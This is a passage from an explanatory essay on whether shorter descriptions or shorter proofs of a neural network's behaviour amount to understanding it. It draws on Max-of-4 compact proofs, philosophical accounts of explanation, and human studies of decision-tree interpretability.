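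They differ in what the program has to do. A program for x only has to output x. The number of inputs that a Max-of-4 network gets right is at most 16.8 million, so it fits into 25 bits. A tiny program can print it immediately, but that output is no evidence that the number is correct. C takes millions of steps to run on the weights because it has to return a valid bound for any weights.

A proof also covers many inputs, while K^t and depth are defined for a single object. We could try to get around this by joining the network's answers to all 16.8 million inputs into one table of about 100 million bits. One program for the table contains the weights and runs the network on every input. It is about 133,000 bits long and, by Gross and colleagues' count, takes 2⁴⁷ steps. Another program outputs the largest number in each input and corrects the roughly 13,400 cases where the network is wrong.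 It is about 240,000 bits long but takes only around 2²⁷ steps. If the time limit falls between the two, only the second program finishes in time to count towards K^t, although it leaves out how the network works. Someone given this program would still need to run the network, or prove something about it, to know that the list of mistakes was complete.

Using the trace as the object doesn't help either. Writing out 5.6 × 10¹⁶ results takes at least 5.6 × 10¹⁶ steps, so no program can produce the trace much faster than by running the network. The trace also can't be much deeper than its own length unless the weights or the text are already that deep. A compact proof saves time because the verifier never produces most of those results.

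## Which kind of compression goes with understanding?

A computer can count the bits or steps in an explanation that no person has ever followed. To decide which count goes with understanding, we need an account of what understanding is, and several philosophers have proposed accounts based on compression.

Philip Kitcher developed an influential version in the 1980s, building on work by Michael Friedman. In Kitcher's account, people explain a fact by deriving it with a pattern of argument that also yields many other facts, and the best explanations get the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. Newton's mechanics does well because one pattern (find the forces, then work out the motion) covers the moon, the tides and a thrown ball. The patterns also have to be strict, since otherwise "God wanted it, so it happened" would explain everything. It hardly matters in this account how long a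 derivation takes.

*Evaluating Explanations* turns unification into a formula. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, it is the average of

log₂ [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · … · P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose E is the statement that two coins always land the same way up. Each coin is still fair, but the pair carries one bit of surprise instead of two, so E scores one bit. However, an explanation that predicts every observation with certainty makes all the probabilities 1 and so scores zero, whether it is a law of nature without exceptions or a list of everything that happened.

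The mathematician Gregory Chaitin summed up the link as "comprehension is compression". In his view, a scientific theory is a program that outputs the observations, and it explains them only if it is shorter than they are. The measure is again Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores the program's running time.

In *Understanding as Compression*, Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. His students, after cramming for an exam, may know a logic derivation of twenty or thirty steps by heart. Wilkenfeld doesn't, but he can rebuild it from a few rules and heuristics. A fellow student of his once memorised an entire proof that a logical system was sound, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

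The definition requires a process for unpacking the description but doesn't count the time this takes. Wilkenfeld limits the time instead by asking what a person can do in their own head. Someone who only knows which button starts a program that makes the predictions doesn't understand much. In effect, this is a time-bounded measure limited by human patience and memory, so it is further from Chaitin's slogan than the title suggests.

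### What the critics add

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, agree that understanding and compression usually go together, but deny that they are the same. Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets into three laws. Rewriting Brahe's catalogue in shorthand would also have shortened it, but wouldn't help anyone predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann think understanding a subject means having a mental model that captures how its parts depend on one another. Someone with such a model doesn't need to store what they can predict, so compression follows as a "shadow" of understanding.

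To judge whether a compression goes with understanding, we can ask which patterns it exploits. The stenographer exploits patterns in the notation, and Kepler those in the planets' motion. A sparse dictionary may exploit patterns in the text that pass through a network almost unchanged. The autoencoders that Heap and colleagues trained on random networks must have done something like this.

A very small set of basic terms can also make a subject harder to follow. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". But "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and "A if and only if B" takes eleven strokes when built from the usual definitions. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this as an objection to unificationism, arguing that the system with one connective is more unified but worse for understanding. Queloz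 and Beckmann reply that the smaller vocabulary makes everything written in it longer, and so lengthens the total description. Whether a compression helps also depends on what one wants to do with it. For someone studying logic itself, they add, the discovery that one connective is enough is a real advance.

In *Compressing Graphs*, Morales Carbonell (2023) argues that understanding takes more than compression. He models what a person understands as a graph of linked items, which the person can then compress. He cites an argument by Gardiner about two robots that have the same information about a topic. One stores it as a plain list, while the other adds explicit connections, a bit like hyperlinks. Gardiner thinks the second robot is better off.

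The links make the second robot's memory longer, at least if the robot could have worked them out from the list. For 1,000 facts with five links each, they take about 50,000 extra bits. But the first robot has to go through the other 999 facts to find what bears on a given one, while the second follows five links. If Gardiner is right, some understanding consists of using more bits to save steps, which favours Gross's side.

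### A table, a slow program and a proof by cases

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a stored list of all sensible conversations up to a certain length. It would talk as well as a person, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence of its own.

Such a table for a Max-of-4 network has 16.8 million entries of six bits each, making it about 750 times as long as the network's weights. But a binary search finds any answer in 24 comparisons, while the network takes about 66,560 operations. Looking up every possible input takes about 400 million comparisons, compared with roughly a trillion operations for the network. If an explanation only needed to have the same outputs and a shorter trace, the table would be an excellent one.

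Looking up an answer in the table takes few steps, but the table fails because it doesn't help anyone prove anything about the network. Suppose the entry for 12, 30, 50, 7 is 50. The only way to confirm that the network also answers 50 is to run it, because the other entries give no information about this one. Checking the whole table therefore takes 16.8 million runs, which is the brute-force proof. A shorter check would need some other argument about the weights, for example that the network attends to the largest number, and that argument would make the table unnecessary.

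Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule out the table more directly. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. The table reproduces the outputs but has no intermediate steps to compare.

A slow program has the opposite fault. A program could in principle play perfect chess by trying every continuation to the end of the game and choosing a move that guarantees the best result. The code would take only a few pages, but Claude Shannon estimated that there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games, so the program would never finish choosing its first move. By Chaitin's standard, someone with the code comprehends perfect play completely, yet they can't tell whether White should win or what to do about a threatened bishop. A grandmaster's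 rules of thumb take longer to write down and are sometimes wrong, but they help in an actual game. The recipe for training a network is also short, but nobody can use it without repeating the training.

Counting the steps of a proof deals with both of these cases, but it has trouble with a third. For any whole number n, the expression

n⁵ − 5n³ + 4n

is divisible by 120. One way to prove this is to test the 120 possible remainders that n can leave when divided by 120. A computer does it in an instant and the proof is complete, but a reader who checks every line still won't know why it works. The other way is to notice that the expression equals (n − 2)(n − 1)n(n + 1)(n + 2), a product of five consecutive numbers. When n is at least 3, dividing this product by 120 gives the number of ways to choose five things from n + 2, which has to be a whole number. (Smaller n give zero or the same products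 with a minus sign.)

Both proofs replace infinitely many checks with a finite amount of work, so both compress the computation enormously. The second is shorter, but the difference looks trivial next to what either proof saves. A better way to compare them is to change the problem. With twenty consecutive numbers instead of five, the proof by cases needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tests, while the counting argument stays almost the same length.

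Compact proofs are similar. The cubic proof for Max-of-4 is largely a check of 179,000 cases, which are no more enlightening than the 120 remainders. The insight is in the argument for why checking them is enough, and it shows in how slowly the proof grows as the inputs get longer. How proof length changes across a family of problems is a better sign of understanding than the length of a single proof.

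### Following a model by hand

Researchers who build models for people to read came to a similar distinction earlier. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) discussed whether a model is simulatable, meaning that a person can take an input and step through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton suggested two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation for a single prediction, because the two can differ greatly in a decision tree. Such a tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and the number of questions in the whole tree can grow much faster than the number on any one path. A full tree with twenty questions on each path has about a million end points, which is too large to read in full, but a person can use it to make one prediction by answering twenty questions.

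*Beyond Sparsity* (2017) uses the second kind to train neural networks. During training, it fits a decision tree to the network's predictions and penalises the network according to the average number of questions the tree needs per input.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested both kinds of compression on people. They asked 69 respondents 98 questions about decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves (end points), and recorded how long each answer took, whether it was right and how hard it seemed. The depth of the deepest leaf that a respondent had to reach for the answer, which ranged from one to seven, mattered most, ahead of the number of leaves, the depth of the whole tree and the number of branches at each split. This supports counting the steps on the path, but a tree with 11 leaves fits on a screen, so total size had little chance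 to make the trees harder to understand.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations in a model's execution trace on one input. In their example, a path with five questions takes 17 operations and one with ten takes 32. They then had 1,000 participants work through decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums turned into a yes or no) and tiny neural networks by hand, and then give the model's answer for a slightly different input. As the number of operations rose, participants took longer and made more mistakes, and the largest networks were too hard for them.

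This is the closest thing to a human test of Gross's measure, applied to one input at a time. But people had to multiply decimals for the networks and only compare numbers for the trees, so the type of work varied along with the amount.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, distinguished kinds of length more carefully. They wrote sets of rules about what food or medicine an alien should get, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't appear to get distracted. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether it would still be right after a change to the input. The table gives the estimated extra seconds per correct answer.

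| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining the concepts by name instead of writing them out in place | 7.9 | 13 |
| One more repetition of each input condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slowed people down far more than extra lines did. Repetition had no significant effect, although it is the first thing a compression program would remove. They had expected naming a concept to save time, since the rules could then refer to it briefly, but people were faster when the concept had no name and the lines were longer.

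None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed. But people were slower and less accurate when asked about a changed input than when asked to work out a recommendation.

The poor result for named concepts is only weak evidence against dictionaries, because every question was about a new alien with new rules, so participants learned each name for a single question. A person has to learn a dictionary once, just as a code has to include it once, and each use then saves a little. Lage and colleagues mention the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only for people who already know the agencies.

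People can also use what they learn from a decision tree to classify new cases. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes experiments that trained people to recognise when a patient needs further tests for cancer. How well people understood a tree varied with its characteristics, and the researchers built a model to predict understanding from them. In a second set of experiments, on Crohn's disease, using the model to choose trees improved both understanding and classification. It may be better to measure which explanations people learn from than to fix one length in advance.

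All of these models are tiny, and their designers chose inputs that people could understand. The studies are good evidence about how much effort it takes to follow an explanation, but they can't show whether an explanation would give anyone an insight like Kepler's.

### Is there a short sketch to find?

If the building blocks are as familiar as Gross told Bushnaq, fitting the explanation into one's head is still a large problem. The forward pass of the four-layer language model from earlier takes about 56 million operations per token. Someone who followed one operation per second, without sleeping, would need almost two years for a single token and would remember hardly any of it by the end.

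Under Wilkenfeld's definition, understanding is mostly fitting the explanation into one's head. That requires concepts that each stand for thousands of operations, as "combustion" does for a car, and nobody has a full set of these for a language model. So Gross and Bushnaq may disagree less than they seemed to. No individual step is mysterious, as Gross says, but Bushnaq is right that even a shortened record of the steps doesn't automatically include the concepts.

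Bushnaq has a demanding test for having the right ones. He wants to be able to sketch Python code that can talk, and to write it himself without using an optimiser to find the numbers. A lookup table would fail because nobody could write it, and the chess program's exhaustive search would be far too slow to hold a conversation.

Passing the test would show how a machine could talk, but not that GPT-4 does it the same way. For the parity task, the hand-built transformer and the trained one were quite different. To connect the sketch to the network, one would still need something like a proof or an experiment on the weights.

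Greenblatt doubts that the sketch exists in the form Bushnaq wants. He guesses that something close to it exists but would be disappointing and mostly unilluminating. There might also be something tremendously complex that would be illuminating to anyone who fully understood it. In that case compression would not bring understanding, because any description short enough for a person to keep in mind would leave out what they wanted to know.

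Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true, which is a reason to hope it is true but not evidence for it. The conjecture allows for networks that have also memorised many facts, so a sketch could put those facts in a big table and still explain how the model uses them.

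Others in the discussion with Bushnaq suggested starting with the TinyStories models, which write children's stories. One of these has a single layer and 21 million parameters, and it writes grammatical English but can't keep a plot coherent. In one sample, a boy called Caleb meets another Caleb. A participant who liked the project guessed that translating such a model into ordinary code would take tens or hundreds of megabytes. At two bytes each, the weights take up 42 megabytes, so the code could easily be larger than the network.

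That is only a guess, and a translation of everything isn't the sketch Bushnaq asked for. Another participant asked him how many lines the code could have, how much worse than GPT-4 it could be, and at which tasks. Without answers, Bushnaq and Greenblatt could disagree about whether a given program was the sketch. A few thousand handwritten lines of code that predicted text about as well as the one-layer model would count against Greenblatt's view, at least for small models.

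### Different lengths for different jobs

Much of this disagreement is about what the explanation is for. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer wants to check the calculation and argue about how a small change in the client's record would have affected the score. If the model is a decision tree, the lawyer needs to follow only one path and perhaps a few near it. The other million end points don't matter to the lawyer, though they would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether courts should use the tree at all.

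It is hard to find a better rule for predicting a Max-of-4 network's output on an ordinary input than "it returns the largest number". The rule takes three comparisons and is right 99.92% of the time. It is short to state and quick to run, and leaving out the attention head doesn't make it less useful for prediction. Someone who only wants predictions should look for a rule with both properties and test it on inputs like the ones they expect.

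An auditor looking for a rare fault cares about the other 0.08% of inputs, roughly 13,400, which the rule gets wrong. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would miss all of these about 45% of the time. The auditor needs an explanation that covers every input, so the right thing to shorten is the work of checking every input.

Even the cubic proof isn't tight enough by itself. On average it guarantees 95.31% accuracy, which leaves about 790,000 inputs unaccounted for, nearly sixty times as many as the network gets wrong. But the verifier can identify which inputs it has counted as correct, so the auditor could run the network on the rest, about a twentieth of the total, and find every mistake. This is a good use for a partial explanation, but it requires listing the leftover inputs, which is impossible for a language model with long inputs.

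To edit the weights, someone needs to divide the network into parts that do recognisable jobs and keep doing them when another part changes. The rule and the lookup table don't show which weights to change, and a proof that the network works may not either. It helps if few parts are active on any given input, because there are then fewer to examine. This was the idea behind removing individual VPD parts to make a model forget how to close an angle bracket.

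The total number of parts matters less to the editor, except when looking for side effects. A part that closes brackets in one sentence might do something unrelated in another, and the editor can only find out by looking at the other inputs that use it. For Max-of-4, the verifier's bound is valid for any weights, so the editor can rerun the verifier on the altered network, in about 2²⁵ operations, to see whether the guarantee still holds.
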